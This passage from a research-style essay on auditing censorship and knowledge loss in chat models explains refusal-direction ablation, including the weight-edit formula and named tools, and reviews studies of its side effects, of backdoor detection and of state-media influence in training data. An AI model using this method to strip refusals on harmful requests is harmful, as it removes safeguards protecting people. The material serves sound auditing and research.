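Suppose activations had only two dimensions and r̂ were (0.6, 0.8). A refused prompt with the activation (5, 10) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2). An answered prompt at (2, 1) has a component of 2 and ends up at (0.8, −0.6). Both results have a component of zero along r̂, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the two prompts apart, and they also lose anything else the model encoded along it.

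An editor can make the change permanent by replacing each weight matrix W that adds to the activations with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Some published copies use variants, which edit the matrices that read the activations or make the subtracted term larger or smaller.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 chat models, removing a single direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. They reported a negligible loss of general ability, which gave the method its reputation for precision. Later studies of other models and editing tools have often measured larger losses.

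One reason for side effects is that r contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and the two may also differ in style, length and subject. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) instead used matched pairs, such as a request for a tutorial on picking a lock and a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. In Qwen3-4B, directions from matched pairs had a consistently larger effect on refusals than directions from unrelated datasets, while random directions had none. An edit based on unrelated datasets therefore probably removes some things that have little to do with refusal.

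### Political censorship and the choice of prompts

People who ablate refusals usually estimate the refusal direction from harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on committing a crime. But a developer may have used different examples to train a model to censor political subjects, and the model may represent that behaviour along a different direction.

Even refusals of harmful requests do not always depend on one direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) estimated two directions for each of four reasoning models, one from the tokens just before the written reasoning and one from the reasoning itself. The two were generally not very similar. The paper scored the ablated models on 24 harmful requests that all four had refused, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. A Llama model distilled from R1 scored 0.89 with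 the direction from the reasoning ablated and 0.29 with the other. The Qwen model distilled from R1 scored slightly higher with the direction from before the reasoning. An auditor who tried only one direction could mistake a failed ablation for a lack of hidden knowledge.

In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Cyberey and Evans looked for a direction linked to censorship in the same distilled Qwen model. Such models often skip their written reasoning when they censor an answer, so a single predicted token can show whether normal reasoning is about to begin. They used this signal to extract a direction for "thought suppression", separately from the one for refusal. Steering the model away from it made normal reasoning more likely. In one example, the steered model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square incident is taboo, including government censorship. An edit based on harmful requests may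 leave such a direction largely in place.

An auditor could instead estimate the direction from censored political questions, but the refused and answered prompts should then cover the same subject, for example questions about modern Chinese history that the model refuses and others that it answers. If the refused prompts are about Chinese politics and the answered ones are about cooking, r also contains the difference between politics and cooking. Removing r could then impair the model only on the suspect topic, and that distortion would not cancel in the adjusted gap.

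### False statements that remain after ablation

A model can also stop refusing and still repeat an official position. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two chat models, Bolt from the American chipmaker NVIDIA and a Qwen model, with ablated copies published by other people. Each model judged 22 pairs of statements about Taiwan's status, the events of 1989 and, as controls, other countries. In the pairs about Taiwan and 1989, one statement matched Beijing's position and the other matched Taiwan's constitutional position or the documented record.

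Ko's score is the probability that the model affirms the second statement minus the probability that it affirms Beijing's, so it runs from −1 (always Beijing's) to +1 (always the other). Ablation removed every refusal about 1989 from the Qwen model and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the language and script. But the ablated copy still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. It also used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 in its own voice. A four-sentence system prompt raised the same copy's scores much further, to between +0.93 and +0.97.

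In Bolt, ablation changed the scores by at most 0.06. It mainly made the model more likely to answer yes to both statements in a pair, which matters for any audit that uses fixed answers. If ablation raises the probability of yes by 10 points for both true and false statements, a test with only true statements will show a 10-point gain even though the answers reveal no new information. Pairing each true statement with a false one removes this effect.

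The script of the question affected the answer much more than ablation did. The original Bolt affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when the sentence was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. The control statements showed no such difference. An auditor working in Chinese should therefore question both models in the same script and report the results for each script separately.

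Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the statements about sovereignty measure political stance as much as knowledge. The statements about 1989 are closer to what an answer key would contain, but there were only three pairs. All four models were also compressed to about 2 bits per weight. In Bolt's ablated copy, rounding undid about half of the edit in 28 of the matrices, so a full edit might have had a larger effect.

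Still, the Qwen result shows how an ablated reference can understate a loss. Suppose an undegraded chat model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The real model refuses 10 of those 80 and answers another 20 falsely, so it scores 50%. If ablation recovers only the refused answers, the reference scores 60%, and the raw gap is 10 points when the true loss is 30. R1 gives stock answers far more often than it openly refuses, so the raw gap could understate its loss even more.

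### Refusals that remain after ablation

Ablation often leaves some refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested ablation on a model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, had trained for military users. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe. The original model answered 3.0% of them. After a moderate edit, it answered 69.5% and still refused 29.0%. A much stronger edit raised the share of answers to 93.1%, but the strongest edit lowered it to 82.7%.

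The results also vary among models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) applied one editing tool, Heretic, to eight models and gave each 100 harmful requests. Zephyr-7B, whose developers trained it with little attention to safety, refused 2, while StableLM-2-12B refused 54. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that some newer models keep more refusals after ablation than their predecessors, although others do not.

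Some of these refusals may not be real, because Young's 2025 comparison counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "sorry" as a refusal. In a check on 900 replies, this method classified 72.2% as answers, while a separately trained classifier classified 95.7% as answers. Most of the replies they disagreed on gave a warning and then answered. The refusal count on a model card often comes from keyword matching on replies to harmful requests, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it and needs to measure the reference model's refusals on the suspect topic. Each remaining refusal on that topic can lower the reference score and make the loss look smaller.

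A model can also fail to answer without refusing. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction taken from before the reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 39.9% of its attempts did not finish within the token limit, compared with 2.4% before the edit. Some of its reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The finished answers readily complied. If the auditor drops the unfinished attempts, the reference will look better than it is, and if the auditor counts them as refusals, the edit will seem to have removed fewer refusals than it did. The auditor should put them in the "no answer" category that base models also need.

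### Losses of general ability

To see what else ablation changes, Young (2025) tested three models before and after editing with three tools, using the public benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). No model lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU or HellaSwag, but the GSM8K scores varied more.

| Model | Unmodified | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
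|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Heretic tries many settings and looks for one that removes refusals with little change to other replies. DECCP, which began as a tool for removing Chinese censorship, and ErisForge make the edit in a single pass. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences could be chance. Yi lost 18.8 points with Heretic, which is too much to be chance. But Young edited each model only once with each tool, so the loss may be due more to one unlucky edit than to Heretic in general.

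Makers of ablated models often publish the KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its replies to harmless prompts. Zero means no change. In Young's tests, Mistral had a higher KL divergence (0.317) than Yi (0.248), yet it lost nothing on GSM8K. The first token of a reply to a simple request is a poor guide to whether the model will get a long calculation right.

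Reasoning models seem to lose more. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four models on AIME 2025 (contest mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (hard reasoning puzzles). Ten of the 12 scores were lower after ablation, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. By this measure, a drop from 60% to 48% is a 20% loss. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single score can shift by several points by chance, but the losses were too consistent to dismiss.

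FitzGerald and colleagues edited their military model at 24 strengths and also tested a published ablated copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table below shows the change in three test scores, each as a percentage of the unmodified chat model's score. TruthfulQA contains questions on which many people hold false beliefs, in fields such as health, law and politics.

| Ablated model | Veterans' questions answered | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
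|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military model, moderate edit | 69.5% | −13.0% | +0.3% | −3.4% |
| Military model, strong edit | 93.1% | −17.3% | +0.8% | −11.8% |
| Military model, strongest edit | 82.7% | −21.8% | −1.7% | −14.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | −17.1% | −18.2% | −27.8% |

In the military model, mathematics scores did not change significantly at any strength, while TruthfulQA scores fell steeply. In Gemma, the two scores fell by about the same proportion, even though its KL divergence was only 0.10. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original military model had answered correctly and a heavily edited copy had not. They found no major pattern. The edited copy's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often.

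An audit that used mathematics as its control topic could badly underestimate the degradation if the military model were its reference. Suppose the undegraded chat model would score 70% on both the suspect topic and mathematics. If the suspect topic behaves like TruthfulQA, the moderate edit lowers the reference score there by 13% of 70, or 9.1 points, and hardly changes the mathematics score, so the adjusted gap is about 9 points too small. With the Gemma copy, the two losses would be 12.0 and 12.7 points, and they would almost cancel.

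Ablation can also affect similar-looking subjects differently. With one fairly strong edit, the military model's score on a test of combat medicine stayed the same, while its score on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. Several control topics are therefore especially useful, because the spread of their raw gaps gives a rough idea of how much distortion to expect on the suspect topic. A sham ablation, which removes a random direction, can help show whether the damage is specific to the refusal direction.

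### Forecasts from models that had nothing to refuse

Test scores can stay the same while a model's judgements change. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes on a task that doesn't lead to refusals. Four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming period. Each model made five predictions per company for each of 18 weeks, giving 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total.

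Two of the four were unmodified chat models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which Fafuła calls "base" models. The other two were ablated copies of them, both published by huihui-ai. Every model received the same analysts' reports, debate transcript and instructions. Each had to choose a direction and a time horizon, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and write one sentence against its own decision. The unmodified models completed all 10,800 predictions without a refusal, so ablation had no refusals to remove.

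Both ablated models were more optimistic. After ablation, Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła calculated these intervals by resampling whole weeks, because predictions made in the same week depend on the same market news. Both versions of each model were given the same evidence, so the market's rise during most of the period can't explain the difference. Ablation also increased optimism in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

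The optimism did not come with better judgement. None of the models beat simply holding the shares, and the ablated Gemma made apparent gains in rising weeks but losses in falling ones.

Other changes were less consistent between the two families. Mean confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma, though the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Qwen chose the shortest horizon, one week, about 55% of the time after ablation, down from 95%, while Gemma chose it nearly every time in both versions.

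After ablation, the models wrote longer sentences against their own decisions and used fewer terms for risk and uncertainty. Per 100 words, these terms fell from 3.68 to 2.73 in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Concessions such as "although" became more common in both. Yet when Fafuła repeated a question, the ablated models were about as consistent as the originals, so the changes in their wording and confidence did not reflect a change in how stable their predictions were.

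Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the data and confirmed only the one about optimism. The planned test of low confidence failed because almost no prediction fell below the threshold of 0.45, and Fafuła adopted the 0.60 threshold after seeing the results. Fafuła also compiled the list of doubt words after the run. The results that rely on the new threshold or the word list are therefore better treated as leads for further work.

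Fafuła concludes that ablation damaged an unrelated process, and argues that a simple loss of inhibition would have raised confidence in both families. That argument depends heavily on Gemma's very small drop. Refusal training may also make a model more cautious in general, and removing some of that caution could make it more optimistic and less likely to use words of doubt. Fafuła allows that the optimism may be part of a broader positivity, and Ko's finding that ablation made Bolt more likely to say yes to opposite statements would fit that explanation.

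Under either explanation, a reference that has become more positive or less hedged can differ from the chat model on questions that nobody censored. If an audit asks how likely an event is, or whether a policy worked, part of the raw gap may come from this general shift. Questions with short factual answers are less affected. The study covers only one task, in Polish, with two model families and ablated models from a single publisher, so the size of the shift on political questions is unknown.

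### Answers where the model should admit ignorance

A good chat model sometimes declines to answer because it doesn't know. If it represents "I don't know" and "I won't help with that" in similar ways, ablating its refusals will also make it less likely to admit that it doesn't know. It will then invent answers, which is a particular problem in an audit about obscure people and suppressed events.

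The most direct evidence for a link comes from Itai and colleagues, who studied three reasons for not answering: a harmful request, an ambiguous question and missing knowledge. To test missing knowledge, they replaced real names in questions with fictional ones, for example asking who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They found a direction for each reason in Qwen3-4B. Subtracting a multiple of a direction made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined, and the directions for one reason also affected behaviour on the others. The three directions share a common component. But they steered the model by fixed amounts rather than ablating its refusal direction, so the size of the effect in an ablated model remains unknown.

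FitzGerald and colleagues' results may show the same problem. One of their test sets contains 1,047 questions generated by a language model, many of them unanswerable. Some use invented terms, and one is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" but doesn't name the carrier. The moderately edited military model answered 76.0% of the set and never responded that it lacked the information. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an unmodified chat model, gave that response to 12.1% of the questions.

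The unedited military model can't show whether ablation caused this. It refused 95.3% of the questions on safety grounds, which left it little chance to admit ignorance, and it cited missing information in only 0.1% of cases. The grading may also have missed some admissions, because a judge model examined only replies that contained a phrase such as "I can't". A clarifying question about which carrier the user meant could have counted as an answer.

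Invented answers can distort the reference score in either direction. Suppose the undegraded chat model would admit ignorance on 20 of 100 questions, while the ablated model guesses on all 20 and gets 4 right. If the score counts only correct answers, the reference is 4 points too high. If the auditor also subtracts a point for each false statement, the reference gains 4 points and loses 16, which makes it 12 points too low.

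An auditor can measure how often the ablated model makes up details by adding questions about people and events that don't exist, such as a fictional Chinese dissident and a fictional South Korean one. If the chat model responds that it doesn't recognize them and the ablated model produces biographies, the auditor needs to check the ablated model's details about real but obscure people against documents. The invented names should cover both topics, because a model may make up details more often on one of them.

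### Checking the files, precision and prompts

Most auditors will use an ablated copy published by someone else, which may differ from the original in more than its refusals. Fafuła had this problem twice. In a pilot study, the original and the ablated model had been compressed to 4 bits with different software, and the ablated copy seemed to express less doubt and to have lost its low-confidence predictions. With uncompressed 16-bit weights, the ablated Gemma gave more low-confidence predictions than the original, and only the change in vocabulary went in the same direction as in the pilot. With five attempts per question, the pilot's predictions disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the final study.

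The second error arose because the ablated Gemma came with an older chat template than the original model. In the first full run, this template wrapped the system prompt in brackets and quotation marks and replaced the line breaks with visible codes. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the rendered prompts and token counts, discarded the ablated model's entire run and repeated it with the original's template. Comparing only the answers would not have revealed the error, because the model still produced sensible predictions.

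These two cases, together with the checks that Ko made on the weights, suggest what an auditor should verify before comparing any scores:

- Files: Confirm that the ablated copy comes from the exact version of the chat model under audit. Compare the weights, configuration, tokenizer (the file that divides text into tokens) and chat template of the two. Ko compared every block of weights and found that only the 100 and 144 blocks that the editors had declared were different.
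- Type of edit: If an editor has removed a single direction from the matrices that write to the activations, every column of a changed matrix should differ from the original by a multiple of r̂, apart from rounding. Other differences point to a variant of the method or to further training, which would make the copy partly an uncensored fine-tune.
- Precision: Run both models at 16 bits if possible. Otherwise, compress both with the same software and settings, and check that the edit has survived. In Ko's Bolt copy and in the 8-bit version of R1-1776, rounding appears to have undone part of the change.
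- Rendered prompts: Save the text that each model actually receives, after the template has been applied, and compare it token by token. Two templates can look different and still give the same result, as Fafuła found with Qwen, where the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases.
- Serving software: Use the same program, sampling settings and length limit for both models. Record how many answers each leaves unfinished.

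Comparing the rendered prompts takes almost no time or compute, since the auditor needs only the tokenizers and templates and doesn't have to run either model. The comparison is worth repeating whenever the serving software changes, because an update can alter how it applies a template even if the files stay the same.

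## What a gap says about where the loss arose

If an adjusted gap remains after these checks, the auditor has to work out which stage of training caused it. Any single comparison leaves several explanations open. Using several references can rule out some of them, and a few further tests help distinguish the rest.

### Patterns across the base, chat and ablated models

In the table below, a model's result on the suspect topic is "good" if it is about as high as the auditor would expect from its control score, and "poor" if it is clearly lower.

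| Result on the suspect topic | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Base good, chat poor | Post-training hid or damaged the knowledge | Ordinary forgetting; an easier prompt for the base model |
| Base poor, chat poor | Pretraining did not supply the facts | The base model already evades the subject; the questions are faulty |
| Base poor, chat good | The prompts failed to get answers from the base model | Post-training taught the facts |
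| Chat poor, ablated good | The chat model has the facts but refuses to give them | Lucky guesses; extra training in the ablated copy |
| Base good, chat poor, ablated poor | Post-training taught omissions or false statements | The ablation failed or damaged the model |
| All three poor | None of the models has the facts | Bad prompts for the base model, together with false statements that ablation leaves in place |

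If the base and chat models both answer poorly, the auditor should give the questions to models from other families. If those models answer correctly, the questions are sound, and the base model either lacks the facts or has learned to avoid stating them, perhaps from instruction data in its pretraining text.

A chat model can outscore its base model and still have been degraded by part of its post-training. Suppose the base model scores 40% and the chat model 60%, but the chat model would have scored 75% without the training suspected of degrading it. That training caused a 15-point loss, but comparing the chat model with the base model shows only a 20-point gain.

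A good result from the ablated model doesn't show when the chat model's refusals arose, since some base models also refuse. If the base model answers well too, post-training probably added the refusals.

When all three models do badly, the base model may still have learned the facts. It may have failed because of its prompts, while the chat and ablated models may share a false account. This pattern therefore needs further tests.

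Averages can hide these patterns, so the auditor should classify each question. Suppose, of 100 questions, all three models get 45 right and all three get 25 wrong. On another 20, the base and ablated models are right and the chat model is wrong. On the last 10, only the base model is right. The base model then scores 75%, the ablated model 65% and the chat model 45%. Of the 30-point gap between the base and chat models, refusals probably account for 20 points, and other forms of degradation or forgetting for 10. Some questions will fall into each group by chance, and a second run of the chat model can help measure how many.

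### A reference matched on ordinary prompts

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai approximate the ideal reference, which is the same chat model without the training that caused the loss. They train a related model (the base model, in their test of political censorship) to reproduce the chat model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The reference picks up the general effects of post-training, but if the prompts contain little about Chinese politics, it has almost no chance to copy any special treatment of that subject.

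The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts and measured the distance and the cosine distance between their activations. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the activations. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations its difference lies above the average for harmless prompts.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the China-sensitive prompts had a z-score of 4.33 by distance and 5.01 by angle. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the scores were 1.76 and 0.85. If the groups' scores follow a normal curve, as they roughly do in the paper, about 20 of 518 groups would exceed 1.76 by chance, and about 100 would exceed 0.85. The Qwen result is therefore much stronger evidence than the DeepSeek one. Both are weaker than the results for models with backdoors (hidden behaviours deliberately trained in), whose scores by angle ranged from 7 to 205.

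Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The difference on China-sensitive prompts was below the average for harmless prompts, so turning a base model into a chat model doesn't always produce the effect. But this is a single control, and Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese text. A model trained on plenty of Chinese text, with no suspected censorship, would have been a better match for Qwen.

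The paper is also inconsistent in its details. One appendix gives different z-scores for Qwen, 4.40 and 3.60. Another describes the suspect Qwen and DeepSeek models as base models, although the paper elsewhere describes the Qwen model as the chat version. An auditor who relies on the method should confirm which checkpoints it compares, because a difference between two base models would not point to post-training as the cause.

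A difference in activations does not show that the chat model's answers are worse. The difference could arise because post-training taught the model to refuse questions about Chinese politics, to repeat slogans, or to answer in more detail. Comparing activations is most useful for finding subjects to examine in an ordinary audit with an answer key.

### State media in the pretraining text

Pretraining can also give a model a political slant, which a comparison with its base model won't reveal because both models have it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of such slants in CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages, by comparing its Chinese documents with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected.

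About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with this news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

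The researchers also gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

The Llama 2 experiment that Fortune reported comes from this study. It is useful here because it varies the pretraining and keeps the post-training constant. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, which were either state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or general web text. They then gave every resulting model the same supervised fine-tuning on English instructions.

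For comparison, the researchers gave the original Llama 2 only the instruction training. They call the result their "base model", although it has had post-training. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government on 144 questions. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the strongest effect. Since all the models had the same post-training, the added pretraining must have caused the difference.

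When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model and the model trained with 64,000 added web documents both answered that it is. The model trained with 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. If an auditor compared this last model with its own checkpoint from just before instruction training, both would probably favour the official account, so the raw gap would be close to zero.

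The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how strongly it affects commercial models. The added documents came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text before, so there was little to offset the new documents. GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable, not which was more accurate, so a model could win most of these comparisons through small differences in tone.

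### Comparing languages to rule out pretraining

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, try to separate the effect of training text from that of deliberate restrictions. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. They tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese and the other models in both Chinese and English.

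When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. Pan and Xu reason that if Chinese training text caused the refusals, the Chinese models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models they tested in both languages refused at least as often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training text may contribute to the refusals but cannot fully explain them.

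This inference depends on how much of the effect of Chinese text carries over into English. Let D be the number of points that Chinese training text adds to the refusal rate in Chinese, and s the share of this effect that also appears in English. Let P be the effect of post-training, assumed to be the same in both languages. If the American models have neither effect,

difference between languages = (1 − s)D

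difference from American models, in Chinese = D + P

Suppose the difference between languages is 6 points and the difference from American models is 30. These measurements fit more than one explanation. If none of the effect of training text carries over into English, training text accounts for 6 points and post-training for 24. If 80% of it carries over, training text accounts for all 30 points and post-training for none.

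Waight and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. The Chinese news they added had its largest effect on answers in Chinese, but it also affected answers in English. Their results don't provide a value of s for the models that Pan and Xu tested, because those models had different pretraining and Waight and colleagues measured favourability rather than refusal.

Post-training may also affect languages differently. Perplexity's fine-tuning seems to have changed R1 much more in English than in Chinese. The size of a gap between languages is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of pretraining.

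Pan and Xu also compare the models on 30 less sensitive questions as a control. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these, which counts against a general explanation such as weaker technology. It is weaker evidence against an effect of training text. Pan and Xu used Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information on the 30 topics was available, so these topics probably also have more coverage in Chinese training text than the more sensitive ones. The 30 topics, listed in the supplement, include Xi Jinping and Deng Xiaoping, while the more sensitive topics include the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo.

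The conclusion is more convincing for refusals than for false statements. News articles are unlikely to teach a model to apologise and decline to answer, and the GPT models rarely refused even though they had memorised phrases from state media. But some apparent refusals may have been honest admissions of ignorance, because the list of refusal phrases included "I don't know".

DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have been trained to avoid the truth about him, or it may have made up an answer because its training data contained little about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can have either cause.

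Comparing models with the same pretraining avoids much of this uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model but censor at different rates, so the difference must come from post-training. Running the 145 questions on DeepSeek-V3-Base would show how much of the remaining loss existed before post-training.

### Facts removed from the pretraining data

A developer can also withhold knowledge by removing texts before pretraining. Neither the base model nor the chat model made from it then learns the facts, so the auditor will find a raw gap of zero between them.

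In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering on facts related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. The filtered model did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, and it showed no apparent loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

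If a base model does badly because it lacks the relevant facts, an ablated copy of a chat model made from it would also do badly, because ablation can't supply them. An uncensored fine-tune might do well, but only if its training examples included those facts. If the fine-tune does well while the base, chat and ablated models all do badly, this suggests that its training added facts missing from the model it is supposed to represent.

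An auditor can use two tests from the same study to distinguish missing facts from suppressed ones. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that were trained on the unfiltered text and then underwent circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject.

- Unrelated training: The researchers trained both kinds of model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their ability to answer the questions, while the filtered models did not improve.
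- An open-book test: The researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question. The filtered models now did well, but the models with circuit breaking still did badly.

In an audit of political history, the open-book test might give the model a short biography of Zhao Ziyang and ask about his house arrest. If a chat model fails without the biography and succeeds with it, it may not know the fact. If it still refuses or contradicts the biography, lack of knowledge cannot be the only problem. Success with the biography is less informative than failure, because a clear passage may also overcome mild suppression. Political training may have different effects from circuit breaking, so the auditor should first try both tests on a model with a planted degradation.

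Pretraining on false texts could also cause the loss, but this may be harder to do than causing it by removing true ones. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers with errors and added them to the mid-training data. This did little to suppress the knowledge, and fine-tuning the filtered models on these texts often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that errors introduced separately into each paper did not add up to a coherent false belief. State-scripted news repeats the same claims in similar words, and Waight and colleagues think this makes it easier for a model to learn. If both explanations are right, an official account is more likely than scattered errors to affect a base model.

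### Checkpoints from each stage

An auditor can locate a loss more precisely when the developer publishes a checkpoint after each stage. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues followed the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute project. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, continues with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method of preference training, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

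The following scores are invented.

| Checkpoint | Suspect topic | Control topic | Adjusted gap from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 66% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 72% | 16 points |
| After preference training | 44% | 74% | 8 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 74% | −1 point |

The adjusted gap between the base model and the final model is 23 points, the sum of the three steps. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the loss, but its 16 points are correct only if the base model's handicap in answering questions is the same on both topics. The 8 points for preference training don't depend on this assumption, because both checkpoints in that comparison are chat models and can take identical prompts. The auditor can therefore be more confident that preference training contributed to the loss, even though its share is smaller.

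*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) applies this approach to refusals of harmful requests, using 60 prompts and a series of released OLMo checkpoints. The base model refused few of the prompts, while every checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning onwards refused nearly all. The refusals therefore arose mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

Later stages still mattered, because ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals much less in the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning than in the later ones, although the direction was similar in all of them. An auditor who ablates an early checkpoint may therefore see less hidden knowledge than one who ablates the final model, even if both models contain the same facts.

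The names of the stages don't always show their order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the branches of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version starts from a checkpoint of the Think version, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning. Comparing the Instruct checkpoint with the base model would therefore measure the combined effects of both rounds.

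The same family includes models called RL-Zero, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If RL-Zero still gives a fact that the Think version leaves out, supervised fine-tuning or preference training is a more likely cause than reinforcement learning. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two versions' reinforcement learning also differed.

Checkpoints from within pretraining can help locate a loss when both the base and chat models do badly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, and two from 5 billion and 50 billion tokens into mid-training. An auditor could put the suspect and control questions to the same three checkpoints. A loss that appears only in the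 two mid-training checkpoints would point to the mid-training data. Comparing only the final base and chat models could not trace the loss to that stage.

If the developer also publishes its training data, the auditor can search the relevant stage for examples about the suspect topic. *Olmo 3* comes with the roughly 100,000 prompts used to train its Think version by reinforcement learning. A language model judge assigned some of the rewards, so the auditor should also check how that judge rates political answers. A censored judge could reward the official account even if no one had written a censored example.

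Repeating a stage with different data gives the strongest evidence. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), outside researchers ran mid-training on OLMo 2 1B from the published checkpoint at the end of the previous stage, then post-trained a treated model and a control with the same settings. An auditor could similarly remove the suspect examples from supervised fine-tuning and then repeat the later stages. The result would be very close to the ideal reference. This is practical for a model with 1 billion parameters and published data, but not for one as large as R1.

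### Why a gap cannot establish intent

Even if an auditor finds the stage that caused a loss, the developer may not have intended it. Haselhorst and colleagues make this point about their Qwen result in their limitations section. Their Llama 2 control suggests that the difference on China-sensitive prompts came from Qwen's post-training, but either deliberate censorship or an accidental side effect could have produced it. One of their appendices nevertheless describes the behaviour as "deliberately post-trained in", although the experiment contains no evidence about what the developer wanted.

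Accidental effects of post-training data are common enough to take seriously. Walsh and colleagues noticed that instructions mentioning a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and answers that began "As an AI language model", which nobody had set out to teach. They removed those instructions from the data for two of their models.

A political loss could arise in a similar way. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from reasoning written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If some of those examples had contained R1's stock answers about Taiwan, the American non-profit that built Olmo could have trained Chinese censorship into its model without knowing it. An audit would then trace the loss to supervised fine-tuning, but the checkpoints alone could not show whether anyone at the non-profit had wanted it. This might take very few examples. Naseh and colleagues found that ten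 stock answers were enough to make a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan.

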